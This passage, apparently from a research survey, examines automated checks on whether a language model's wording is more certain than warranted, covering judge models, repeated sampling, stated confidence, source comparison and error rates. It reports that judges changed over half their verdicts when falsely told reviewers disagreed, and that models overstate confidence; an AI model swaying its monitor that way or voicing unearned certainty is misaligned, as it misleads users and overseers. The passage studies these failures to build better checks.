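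Splitting a long answer into claims should help, but it can separate a claim from its hedge. If an answer begins with "I'm less sure about the timing" and gives a predicted recovery date three sentences later, the judge needs both sentences to score how certain the prediction sounds.

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) notes that sentence structure can affect how confident a text sounds in ways that are hard to capture from hedges alone. Some evidence suggests that model judges recognize caution better than boldness. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human and model ratings of 300 samples agreed moderately on "guardedness" (0.51, where 1 is perfect) but barely on "boldness" (0.16). The result is only suggestive because these are broad personality traits, but it matters because a check for overconfidence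 needs to recognize boldness.

Hedges may not carry the same force in translation. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) collected expressions of certainty and uncertainty from ten people per language and trained a separate classifier for each language. A developer who has tested a judge only in English should probably do similar work before using it in another language.

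A judge should rate how certain a claim sounds regardless of whether it is true, but its own knowledge may affect the rating. Tao and colleagues cite a finding by Belem and others that the numbers models assign to hedges are highly sensitive to what the models already believe. If a judge recognizes that a confident claim is false and lowers the claim's decisiveness score as a result, the gap that should trigger a flag shrinks, and the check could miss the error. Yeh and colleagues collected ratings of individual hedges using sentences that nobody could verify, such as "The neighbour is home," which should reduce this effect.

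A judge's score can depend on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with the text being judged. When Gani and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite one short answer per prompt, the correlation between its scores and human ratings was 0.44. With 20 answers per prompt, the correlation rose to 0.83. On longer texts, the same change lowered it from 0.60 to 0.49.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tested how stable the verdicts of nine leading models were on 14 judging tasks, using items on which judges were likely to be uncertain. The researchers repeated questions, added meaningless strings of characters to the prompt and swapped the order of opposing arguments. On average, this changed between 2% and 9% of a model's verdicts.

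Arguing with the judges had a much larger effect. In two of the tasks, the judges assessed how much an answer to a political question hedged. On the yes-or-no version, expressing mild doubt changed 12% of verdicts, and falsely claiming that independent reviewers disagreed changed 54%. That task had no known right answers, but on tasks that did, the changes were mostly for the worse.

A check that scores each answer once would face only the smaller kind of instability. But developers should be wary of letting the model that wrote an answer argue against a flag. Using several judges would also help, because the Meta researchers found that disagreement among models was the best inexpensive sign that a verdict would change.

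### The limits of a good score

Judge models can estimate decisiveness well enough to be useful for short English answers with familiar hedges, especially if the developer tests them on the kind of text the product generates. But an answer's decisiveness is a poor indicator of the model's confidence. In the survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, the correlation between predicted assertiveness and what they call the model's internal certainty was only 0.064. They measured internal certainty using a form of verbalized confidence, the confidence a model states when it answers, rescaled to match the model's accuracy.

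The figure of 0.064 probably exaggerates the mismatch, because the researchers deliberately changed the assertiveness of many of the explanations. In a separate comparison on a large set of political statements, they found a higher but still weak rank correlation of 0.3.

Even a perfect judge of how certain a sentence sounds would score the sentences about antibiotics and Friday almost the same, as a word list would. The check also has to estimate how much certainty each sentence deserves, which is harder.

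## What can a check use to decide how much certainty is warranted?

A check can estimate how much confidence is warranted by asking the model the same question again, reading the probabilities it assigned to its words, asking it to state its confidence as a number, interpreting its hedges, or comparing the answer with a document. Only the document can supply information that the model lacks. The other four methods measure the model's own confidence, which may not match its accuracy.

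### Asking the same question again

If a model knows a fact, it should give much the same answer every time, whereas its guesses should vary. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned this idea into a formula. For a claim *A* and *K* further answers to the same question:

conf(*A*) = 1 − (number of further answers that contradict *A*) / *K*

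Suppose a user asks how long some eye drops keep after opening, without pasting in the leaflet, and the model answers "three months". The check puts the question to the model ten more times and gets these (invented) answers:

| Answer | Times given | Contradicts "three months"? |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 4 | No |
| 28 days, or four weeks | 3 | Yes |
| Six months | 2 | Yes |
| One year | 1 | Yes |

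Six of the ten contradict the claim, so its confidence is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. If "three months" has a decisiveness of 0.95, the gap is 0.55 and the check flags the claim.

The check needs a judge model to decide which answers contradict the claim, which seems to be the easy part when answers are short. Yona, Aharoni and Geva labeled 100 examples by hand, and the confidence scores from their labels had a correlation of 0.97 with their judge's scores.

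Longer answers are harder to compare because they may not mention the claim. Liu and Cohan count a contradiction as 1, agreement as 0 and an unclear case as 0.5. Suppose none of ten further answers about the cold mentioned honey, and the judge marked them all as unclear. The claim about honey would get a confidence of 0.5 under this rule and 1 under the rule that counts only contradictions, although the answers contain no information about honey.

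Sampling takes a lot of computation. With *K* = 10, checking the three-claim answer about the cold requires ten extra answers and 30 comparisons. Liu and Cohan use 20 further answers but consider 10 sufficient for similar methods. Ten is still a small sample. If the model contradicts a claim half the time in the long run, ten samples will give a confidence from 0.3 to 0.7 about nine times in ten, so chance alone can produce an error as large as the 0.2 margin used earlier.

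A popular variant, semantic entropy, measures how scattered the answers are. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the steps. The program groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other, so "28 days" and "four weeks" share a group. It then takes each group's share of the answers, *p*, and computes:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The shares in the example are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so *H* = 1.28 with natural logarithms. If all ten answers had different meanings, *H* would be log 10. Dividing by that value gives 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

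High entropy is a good warning that the model is guessing, but entropy doesn't measure support for a particular claim. If the six contradicting answers had all been "28 days", the scaled entropy would fall to 0.29, which looks more reassuring. But confidence in "three months" would still be 0.4, and "28 days" would now be the most common answer.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method to single claims by sorting the further answers into those that support the claim, those that contradict it and those that do neither. The entropy across these groups is zero whether all ten answers support the claim or all ten contradict it, so a check would have to use the group the answers fell into as well as the entropy.

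Neither version catches an error that the model repeats. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when a small model, Llama 3 8B, answered each question in a reading test ten times, all ten outputs were identical for about 12% of its hallucinations. A check would give each of those wrong answers a confidence of 1. The share could be quite different for other models or tests. It also excludes errors repeated in different words, which would pass the check too.

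*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and others introduced in 2024 to estimate the entropy with less computation. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, so it doesn't need all the extra answers. It still estimates the model's consistency, so it probably has the same problem with repeated errors.

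### The probabilities behind the words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gives "three" a probability of 0.8 and then gives "months" 0.9, the probability of the phrase is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Multiplying penalizes long answers, so many methods average over the tokens instead. Others measure the entropy at each step, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

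The model already computes these probabilities, so using them takes almost no extra computation. However, *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models may not provide the full set, in which case a developer has to go back to sampling.

These probabilities also apply to the wording of an answer rather than the fact it states. Suppose a model gives "28 days" a probability of 0.45 and "four weeks" another 0.45. The model's total probability for that answer is 0.90, but a check that uses only the phrase the model writes will get 0.45. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers with the same meaning before measuring uncertainty.

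Different measures of a model's confidence can give different results. Gani and colleagues applied three to the same text: one based on token probabilities, one that combines these with the model's internal activity, and one based on repeated sampling. For QwQ-32B on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the average confidence was 0.61 by token probabilities, 0.82 with internal activity and 0.70 by sampling. Some of the difference may come from scale, since the researchers had to choose a formula to convert the token measure to a range from 0 to 1. A check has the same problem, and the choice of measure alone could determine whether it flags a claim.

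### Asking the model for a number

A much simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) showed that a model could be trained to state its confidence. Tian and others found in 2023 that just asking often worked. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that in models that companies had tuned with human feedback, the stated numbers were often better calibrated than the token probabilities.

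Broader tests were less encouraging. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), work by Xiong and others in 2024 and a similar study found that models were systematically overconfident, that the wording of the prompt had large effects, and that no method of asking was best everywhere. The paper also cites a possible explanation from 2025: the number a model states may depend too little on the answer it has just given.

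The problem persists in newer models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 leading models with the Brier score, which squares the gap between each answer's stated confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline despite reasonable accuracy.

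Always stating 50% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.25, whether the answers are right or wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, all ten models that Wang and colleagues tested scored worse, from 0.33 to 0.79. GPT-4.1 mini stated 91% confidence on average, and its confidence was typically 84 points away from its accuracy. The exam is designed to be very hard, and overconfidence worsens the Brier score most on hard questions, so these figures shouldn't be read as typical of everyday questions.

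A strong model's stated confidence can be informative on easier questions. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well confidence scores rank answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On clear questions with one right answer, GPT-4.1's stated confidence scored 0.86, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 0.43.

Wang and colleagues also asked whether models act on the confidence they state. They told each model that a right answer would earn one point, declining to answer would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose λ points. With confidence *c*, answering is worth *c* − (1 − *c*)λ points on average, so a model should answer only if:

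*c* ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and with a penalty of 100, at least 99%. The models almost never declined to answer, even at the highest penalties, and their stated confidence barely changed. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers then applied the formula to the models' stated confidence themselves, instead of letting the models decide whether to answer. With penalties of 10 or more, this improved all ten models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5 mini's score, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. This is good evidence for an external check, because applying a fixed rule to the stated confidence worked better than leaving the decision to the model. But all ten scores were still below 0, which is the score for declining every question.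 A developer who uses stated confidence should first rescale it using questions with known answers.

### The model's own hedges

A check could use a model's own hedges to decide how much certainty is warranted, provided the model hedges consistently. For example, a model might write "perhaps" mostly when it is 90% confident. Readers would misunderstand the word, but a check could map it to that confidence level and correct the wording.

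Liu and Cohan tested this idea on 13 models and 11 datasets, including factual questions, science exams and tests of reasoning. For each hedge, they measured the model's intrinsic confidence by repeated sampling and averaged it over all the sentences containing that hedge. They call this average "marker internal confidence". They also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker, and ignored markers that a model used fewer than ten times in a task.

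Within one task, each hedge's meaning was fairly stable. Using a hedge's average confidence to predict the model's confidence in new sentences gave a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the average came from a different task, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. This is partly because, for many models, the same words went with higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate. A check that learned its dictionary from easy questions would therefore overestimate the model's confidence on hard ones.

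The hedges also had similar values. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of these values was only 8% to 29% of their average, although the models' confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. The newest models in the study, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the smallest errors but also the smallest spread, at 8%. Their low errors may be less impressive than they look, because a hedge's value is easy to predict if all the hedges mean nearly the same thing.

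For most models, the ranking of markers appeared similar from task to task. The average correlation between rankings was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it fell to 0.39 when only sentences with a hedge were counted. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. So the presence of a hedge gives some information about these models' confidence, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" gives much less.

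*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the tone of a user's prompt can also raise the confidence a model expresses without bringing it closer to the confidence in its token probabilities. A check that relied on the model's wording could then pass a claim because the user had asked the question in a confident tone.

### Comparing claims with a source

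If the user has pasted in the leaflet for the eye drops, the check can use that instead of the model's own confidence. It can find the passage about storage and have a judge model decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. A contradiction, such as a claim of "three months" when the leaflet gives 28 days, should bring the warranted confidence close to zero.

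When there is no leaflet, the check can look for a source. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) describes a system called SAFE, which splits a long answer into claims and uses a language model with a search engine to verify each one. A medical product could similarly verify claims against a clinical guideline. Each claim requires a search and at least one comparison.

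The comparison has to cover a claim's strength as well as its subject. A guideline that describes the evidence on honey as modest supports "Honey may ease your cough" but not "Honey will stop your cough", and a judge that looks only for a matching topic would pass both. The developer also has to decide how to treat claims the document doesn't mention. Any one document omits most true statements about colds, so treating every missing claim as unsupported would flag a lot of ordinary knowledge. Using the model's own confidence for those claims seems more sensible, provided the developer accepts that claims in the same answer will be judged by two different standards.

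A wrong source is more dangerous than a missing one, because it can make the answer wrong and the confidence signals unreliable at the same time. Zhou and colleagues had a language model add plausible errors to the supporting passages for 3,000 questions. They asked three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answer each question 15 times with no passage, the correct passage or the altered one.

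Correct passages made the models more accurate, while altered ones often made them consistently wrong. When a model mostly got a question right without help but mostly got it wrong with the altered passage, the uncertainty in the most confident parts of its answers stayed low, as calculated from the scores behind the token probabilities. Repeated sampling would probably fail here too if every sample included the same bad passage. A classifier that used the models' internal activity was better than these uncertainty scores at finding unreliable answers. For a developer, though, the more obvious precaution is to check important claims against a second source that the model hasn't seen.

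### How closely current wording follows confidence

Once researchers can measure a model's intrinsic confidence, they can test how well its wording matches. The faithfulness score described earlier (1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence) has a weakness when used to compare models. A model that never hedges always has a decisiveness of 1, so its average faithfulness equals its average confidence. If its average confidence is 0.9, it scores 0.9 without expressing any doubt.

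Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore introduced cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation), the version mentioned earlier that weights all confidence levels equally. It sorts answers into ten confidence bins, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1, averages the faithfulness within each bin, and then averages the ten results. A model that never hedges now scores about 0.5, because its faithfulness falls from very high in the top bin to very low in the bottom one.

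A model whose wording ignores its confidence can score above 0.5, the score usually taken to mean that wording and confidence are unrelated. A model that never hedges does score 0.5, but one that gave every claim a decisiveness of exactly 0.5 would score 0.75, because its gap would average 0.25 across the bins.

Most real models score lower than that. In 2024, Yona, Aharoni and Geva found scores of 0.52 to 0.57 for GPT and Gemini models with an ordinary prompt. Asking the models to hedge when unsure helped a little, with a best score of 0.70. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports scores near or below 0.5 without such a request and up to 0.2 higher with one. Leading models in 2026 still score between 0.5 and 0.7, though *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from training models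 specifically for this.

Reasoning models might be expected to do better because they write out a long chain of steps before answering, which gives them room to express doubt. Gani and colleagues tested this in June 2026 by comparing how decisive each step was with the model's confidence in it. Measuring that confidence took many samples, with ten continuations drawn at each of up to 20 steps, or as many as 200 for one chain of reasoning.

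Reasoning models mostly scored between 0.64 and 0.78. These scores aren't comparable with the 0.5 to 0.7 for other models, because the reasoning models were scored with cMFG*, a variant of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model actually shows. Ordinary cMFG becomes unstable when many of its bins are empty, as they often are for reasoning models.

A better comparison is between two versions of the same model. The researchers gave graduate-level questions to Llama 3.1 8B and to a version that other researchers had trained on long examples of reasoning. Average decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 with the training, while confidence measured by token probabilities rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79. The cMFG* score fell from 0.80 to 0.60. The trained version wrote more hesitation and self-correction, but a check that treated "Wait, let me reconsider" as a sign of real doubt would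 have underestimated its confidence, as measured by token probabilities.

### Why the model is unsure

All these methods produce a single number, which can't show why the model is unsure. Goloburda and colleagues designed a test to separate some of the causes. They started with questions that have several correct answers and used GPT-5 to write three versions of each, which people then checked. The first version had a single right answer. The second accepted any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third left out a key detail, so nobody could answer it without asking what the user meant.

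They ran 16 confidence measures on five models with 539 of these triplets. The table shows how well three of the measures ranked the answers, on the same scale as before, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). For the last column, they mixed ambiguous questions with clear ones and counted an answer to an ambiguous question as correct only if the model asked for clarification.

| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | Ambiguous questions mixed in |
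|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

All 16 measures got worse in both harder settings, but for opposite reasons. When a question has several right answers, a model's uncertainty looks higher than it is. If five cough remedies are equally good, a model that has learned all five may give each a probability of 0.2, and repeated sampling will produce a mixture of them. Counting only real contradictions should help, since recommending ginger tea doesn't contradict recommending honey.

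Ambiguous questions make a model look more sure than it should be. The models hardly ever asked for clarification, and they often settled on one reading of the question and answered it consistently. This is a serious problem when checking "You will be better by Friday." If the model assumes each time that the cold began a few days ago, all ten further answers could agree on Friday, and the check would pass the claim.

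Each cause calls for its own wording:

| Cause of doubt | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| The question is ambiguous | "It depends on when your symptoms started." |
| The model lacks the fact | "I don't know how long these drops keep, but the leaflet should give a limit." |
| The evidence is disputed | "Studies disagree about whether zinc shortens colds." |
| Several answers are right | "Honey is one option." |

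When several answers are right, the reply doesn't need to express doubt. Disputed evidence, which Goloburda and colleagues didn't test, may be especially hard to detect from the model alone, because a model that has learned one side of a dispute could repeat it consistently. A check that compares the claim with several sources may find one that supports it and another that contradicts it.

A check could try to measure the causes of uncertainty separately. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) compared models' internal activity on pairs of nearly identical sentences, one ambiguous and one not. The average difference gave a direction in each model's activity that represents ambiguity. Pushing the activity along that direction changed the models' judgments of whether a sentence was ambiguous, though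 only weakly. Using these directions to guide further training greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy. A signal like this could help a check choose between asking the user a question and admitting that the model doesn't know, but only if the developer has access to the model's internal activity.

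## How often would such a check be wrong?

A check will make mistakes whenever its confidence signal gives similar scores to sound and unjustified claims. AUROC measures how well the signal separates the two, on a scale from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). Published values for factual questions are well above 0.5 but too low for a check to avoid frequent mistakes.

### What the AUROC figures imply

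Yona and colleagues gathered AUROC values for signals that separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. On realistic factual questions, most fell between 0.70 and 0.85. Farquhar and others found that semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers vary in meaning, averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4's best result on medical questions was also 0.79, and GPT-4o mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies.

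These models are old, and newer ones contain more factual knowledge. But Yona and colleagues argue that most gains in factual accuracy have come from adding knowledge, and that models have improved much less at distinguishing the questions they can answer correctly from those they can't.

To show what such values cost, they simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with an AUROC of 0.71 and almost perfect calibration. The simulated model declined to answer whenever its confidence fell below a cutoff. Cutting wrong answers from 25% to 5% of all questions meant discarding 52% of the right answers. Here is the result per 1,000 questions:

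| | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cutoff | 750 | 250 | 0 |
| Cutoff that meets the 5% target | 360 | 50 | 590 |

Even after the model discards that many right answers, about one in eight of the remaining answers is wrong, because the 5% is a share of all questions, not just of the answers given. With an AUROC of 0.85, the model would still have to discard about 28% of its right answers. That share drops below 5% only when the AUROC reaches 0.95, which Yona and colleagues say is far above what any reported method achieves on questions that demand a lot of knowledge.

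### Hedging instead of withholding

Yona and colleagues argue that hedging avoids this loss. Suppose a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers. Withholding them all would prevent 40 errors but lose 60 right answers. If the model hedges instead, the user gets all 100 answers with a warning that they are doubtful. Yona and colleagues regard a hedged wrong answer as a hypothesis for the user to consider, and reserve "hallucination" for confident errors.

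This is a good reason to prefer hedging to blocking, but hedging doesn't make the check better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The 60 right answers carry the same hedge as the 40 wrong ones, so the user has to work out which are which. If the simulated model had hedged the 590 answers it withheld, 390 of them would have been right. A hedged right answer is more useful than a missing one, but how much more depends on what readers do with it.

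### Whether better probes could help

A more optimistic view is that models already represent truth in their internal activity, and that researchers need better probes, the small classifiers that read this activity. Some results look very good. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA.

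The HaluEval-QA result is less impressive than it looks, because a simple measure from the models' first layer scored 0.866 to 0.941 on the same test. A model has done very little processing by that point, so the right and wrong answers probably differ in superficial ways that a probe could also learn.

*PARALLAX* (2026) retested several probes and found five of them near chance, including the semantic entropy probes described earlier. The best one, DRIFT, reached 0.73 on TruthfulQA and averaged 0.88 on HaluBench. Token probabilities were almost useless, at 0.54 on TruthfulQA and 0.51 on RAGTruth, because the models gave high probabilities to wrong words too. In medicine, *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports probe AUROCs of 0.767 to 0.863.

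Probes could still improve. DRIFT scored higher on TruthfulQA with larger models, from 0.59 at 4 billion parameters to 0.81 at 72 billion. Yona and colleagues welcome this research but doubt that one internal signal of truth covers the huge number of obscure facts, partly because earlier probes often failed on new kinds of questions. For now, probes give developers with access to a model's internal activity a useful extra signal, but they don't reliably reach 0.95.

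### From a score to a count of mistakes

AUROC summarizes a signal's performance across every possible cutoff, but a check has to use a single one. At that cutoff, sensitivity is the share of unjustified claims that the check flags, and specificity is the share of sound claims that it leaves alone.

Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 flat claims, meaning plain statements with no hedge, and 100 of them are unjustified. A check with 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity produces these results:

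| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unjustified claims | 70 | 30 |
| 900 sound claims | 180 | 720 |

Only 70 of the 250 flags, or 28%, are right. The check flags a much smaller share of the sound claims, but there are nine times as many of them. In general, if *u* is the share of claims that are unjustified, then:

share of flags that are right = *u* × sensitivity / [*u* × sensitivity + (1 − *u*) × (1 − specificity)]

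The share of flags that are right falls as the chatbot gets better. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims were unjustified, the same check would flag 14 of them and 196 sound ones, so 7% of its flags would be right. A developer who tests a check on a collection where half the claims are unjustified will therefore greatly overestimate how often its flags are right in use.

If the scores of sound and unjustified claims follow two bell curves of equal width, the check in this example has an AUROC of about 0.83, near the top of the usual range. The developer can raise the cutoff to reduce false alarms, but the check then misses more unjustified claims. The table shows the results of three cutoffs for the same signal and 1,000 claims. The second and third rows rely on the bell-curve assumption.

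| Specificity | Unjustified claims flagged (of 100) | Sound claims flagged (of 900) | Flags that are right | Answers with ten sound claims flagged at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70 | 180 | 28% | 89% |
| 95% | 39 | 45 | 46% | 40% |
| 99% | 17 | 9 | 65% | 10% |

The last column shows what users would experience. If an answer contains ten sound claims, a check with 80% specificity has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of passing them all, so it would needlessly change something in about 89% of such answers. This calculation assumes that the check's mistakes are independent, but they would probably cluster, since a topic that causes one mistake may cause several in the same answer. Clustering would concentrate the false alarms in fewer answers without changing the average of two per answer.

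### Choosing the cutoff

The right cutoff depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *M* be the cost of missing an unjustified claim and *H* the cost of hedging a sound one. If a claim has a probability *p* of being unjustified, passing it costs *pM* on average, and flagging it costs (1 − *p*)*H*. The check should therefore flag the claim if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to:

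*p* > *H* / (*H* + *M*)

If missing an unjustified claim is as bad as flagging a justified one, the check should flag only claims that are more than 50% likely to be unjustified. If a miss is nine times as bad, the cutoff should be 10%. It would be 1% for a drug dose if a miss there were 99 times as bad, and it could be well above 50% for film trivia, where a needless hedge might be more of a nuisance than a missed error.

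The relative harm of the two kinds of error also helps a developer choose between the rows of the last table. Lowering specificity from 95% to 80% catches 31 more unjustified claims but adds 135 needless hedges. That is worth doing only if missing an unjustified claim is more than about 4.4 times as bad as adding a needless hedge.

This assumes that flagging an unjustified claim removes all the harm. If it removes only a fraction *r*, the cutoff becomes *H* / (*H* + *rM*). If *M* is nine times *H* and hedges prevent half the harm, the cutoff rises from 10% to 18%. If readers ignore hedges completely, *r* is zero and hedging is never worthwhile.

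The formula also requires the probability that a claim is unjustified, and the gap between decisiveness and warranted confidence is not a probability. A developer can estimate this probability by having people label a sample of claims and measuring how often claims with each size of gap are unjustified. The developer can then set the margin *m* to the gap at which that frequency equals the cutoff.

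### Judges that approve too much

Many checks would rely on a judge model to decide whether a claim's certainty is justified, and judge models make characteristic errors. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high-school assignments and then assess one another's feedback. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models.

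Most of the judges recognized at least 96% of the valid feedback but no more than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy did not reflect this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would still have been right more than 92% of the time.

If a certainty check had the same rates, it would flag 25 of the 100 unjustified claims in the earlier example, along with 36 justified ones. Code feedback is a different task and newer models may do better, but a developer should measure how many unjustified claims a judge catches before trusting its approval.

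Gemini 2.5 Pro, the exception, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Under the bell-curve assumption, those rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.78, roughly the same as for a judge that catches 25% of invalid feedback and accepts 96% of valid feedback. Gemini therefore seems to have been stricter without being better at telling valid feedback from invalid.

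Combining judges helped a little. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid caught 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues did better with a statistical correction that estimated, to within 1.2 percentage points, how often each model's feedback was valid. This is useful for comparing models, but it only corrects an average, so a check can't use it to decide which claims to flag.

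A judge's stated confidence can differ widely from its accuracy, which matters if a developer wants to use only the confident verdicts. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on 350 pairs of responses, each with one correct response and one that was subtly wrong. The best judge, Qwen3-235B, had an accuracy of 77%, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 12 points on average. GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 63% and a gap of 26 points, and GPT-4o had an accuracy of 50% and a gap of 39 points.

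Some of the other models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the scoring may also have penalized inconsistent or unusable verdicts, which would widen the gaps. Still, a judge's stated confidence clearly needs rescaling, as an answering model's does.

### What the judge can see

Giving a judge the source behind a text can improve its accuracy more than using a more expensive judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, with and without the source. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where 0.5 is chance. On a collection of factual claims, the judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, which is slightly better than the 0.75 of the check in the worked example.

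In one of their cases, the system was underconfident. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages it had found didn't give enough information. A judge with access to the passages identified one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Without them, the judge found nothing wrong in three separate attempts, so a judge with no source to compare against can miss an error in a cautiously worded answer.

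The judge kept 98% of its ability to find errors when given only the most relevant 11% of the source, so a check could send it just the passages nearest to each claim.

A badly informed judge can also make answers worse if the check sends them back for revision. When a model revised its work using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the user's instructions, the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without giving it feedback raised the share to 87%.

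Even with a source, deciding that a claim is too strong seems harder than deciding that it is supported. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged 482 claims from computer science papers. The judge was given an evidence sheet listing each paper's methods and results, but not the full paper. Two PhD students then labeled 40 of the claims using the same sheet, without seeing the judge's labels.

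Both students agreed with the judge on 9 of the 12 claims it labeled "supported", but at least one student disagreed with it on every one of the 12 claims it labeled "overstated" or "contradicted". The students and the judge had the same material, so missing evidence can't explain this. The task was difficult for people too, and the students agreed with each other on only 30 of the 40 claims.

The sample was small, at 12 claims, and not typical, since GPT models had retracted nearly all of them when revising the papers. But if 28% of such labels were right, as in the worked example, a random sample of 12 would contain at least one correct label about 98% of the time. Liao and colleagues decided not to draw conclusions from the judge's labels. A certainty check would act on the "overstated" label, so a developer should have people review a sample of flagged claims before letting the check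 rewrite anything.

### Shared blind spots

A judge is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the model it is checking. Two models from one company may have learned from much the same text and been trained similarly afterward. If that text often wrongly gave three months as the limit for a certain kind of eye drops, one model might state that limit confidently and the other might confirm it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that, in clinical text, a GPT judge may give high scores to errors that GPT models generally fail to recognize.

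*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows the effect in test scores. Judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it too. The overestimate was especially large for models from the judge's own company or family.

Choosing a judge from another company helps less than one might expect. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how often judges made the same mistake when choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one test, but pairs of them erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With error rates near 8%, this means that when one judge in a pair was wrong, the other was also wrong about 60% of the time.

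Shared errors also weaken a panel of judges. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel provides about as much independent evidence as this number of judges:

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Hossain and colleagues made ten judges from five smaller open models by prompting each model in two ways. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges. Judges with different prompt styles shared errors about as much as judges with the same style. Adding a second training run of one model also made little difference. Mixing leading models with smaller ones diversified the errors more, but on one test the majority vote of the three leading models alone was slightly more accurate than that of the mixed panel.

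Even judges of different types can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models" and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. A source document is probably a better safeguard than another judge's opinion, because it can contain a fact that all the models get wrong. Developers should also test a judge on real mistakes made by the model it will check, since it may miss those mistakes even if it catches another model's.

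### What a statistical guarantee covers

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) aim to set a formal limit on a judge's errors, such as "with 95% confidence, no more than 10% of the verdicts it gives are wrong." The judge gives a verdict on an answer only when its uncertainty is low enough. Otherwise, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still too uncertain, it leaves the answer for a person.

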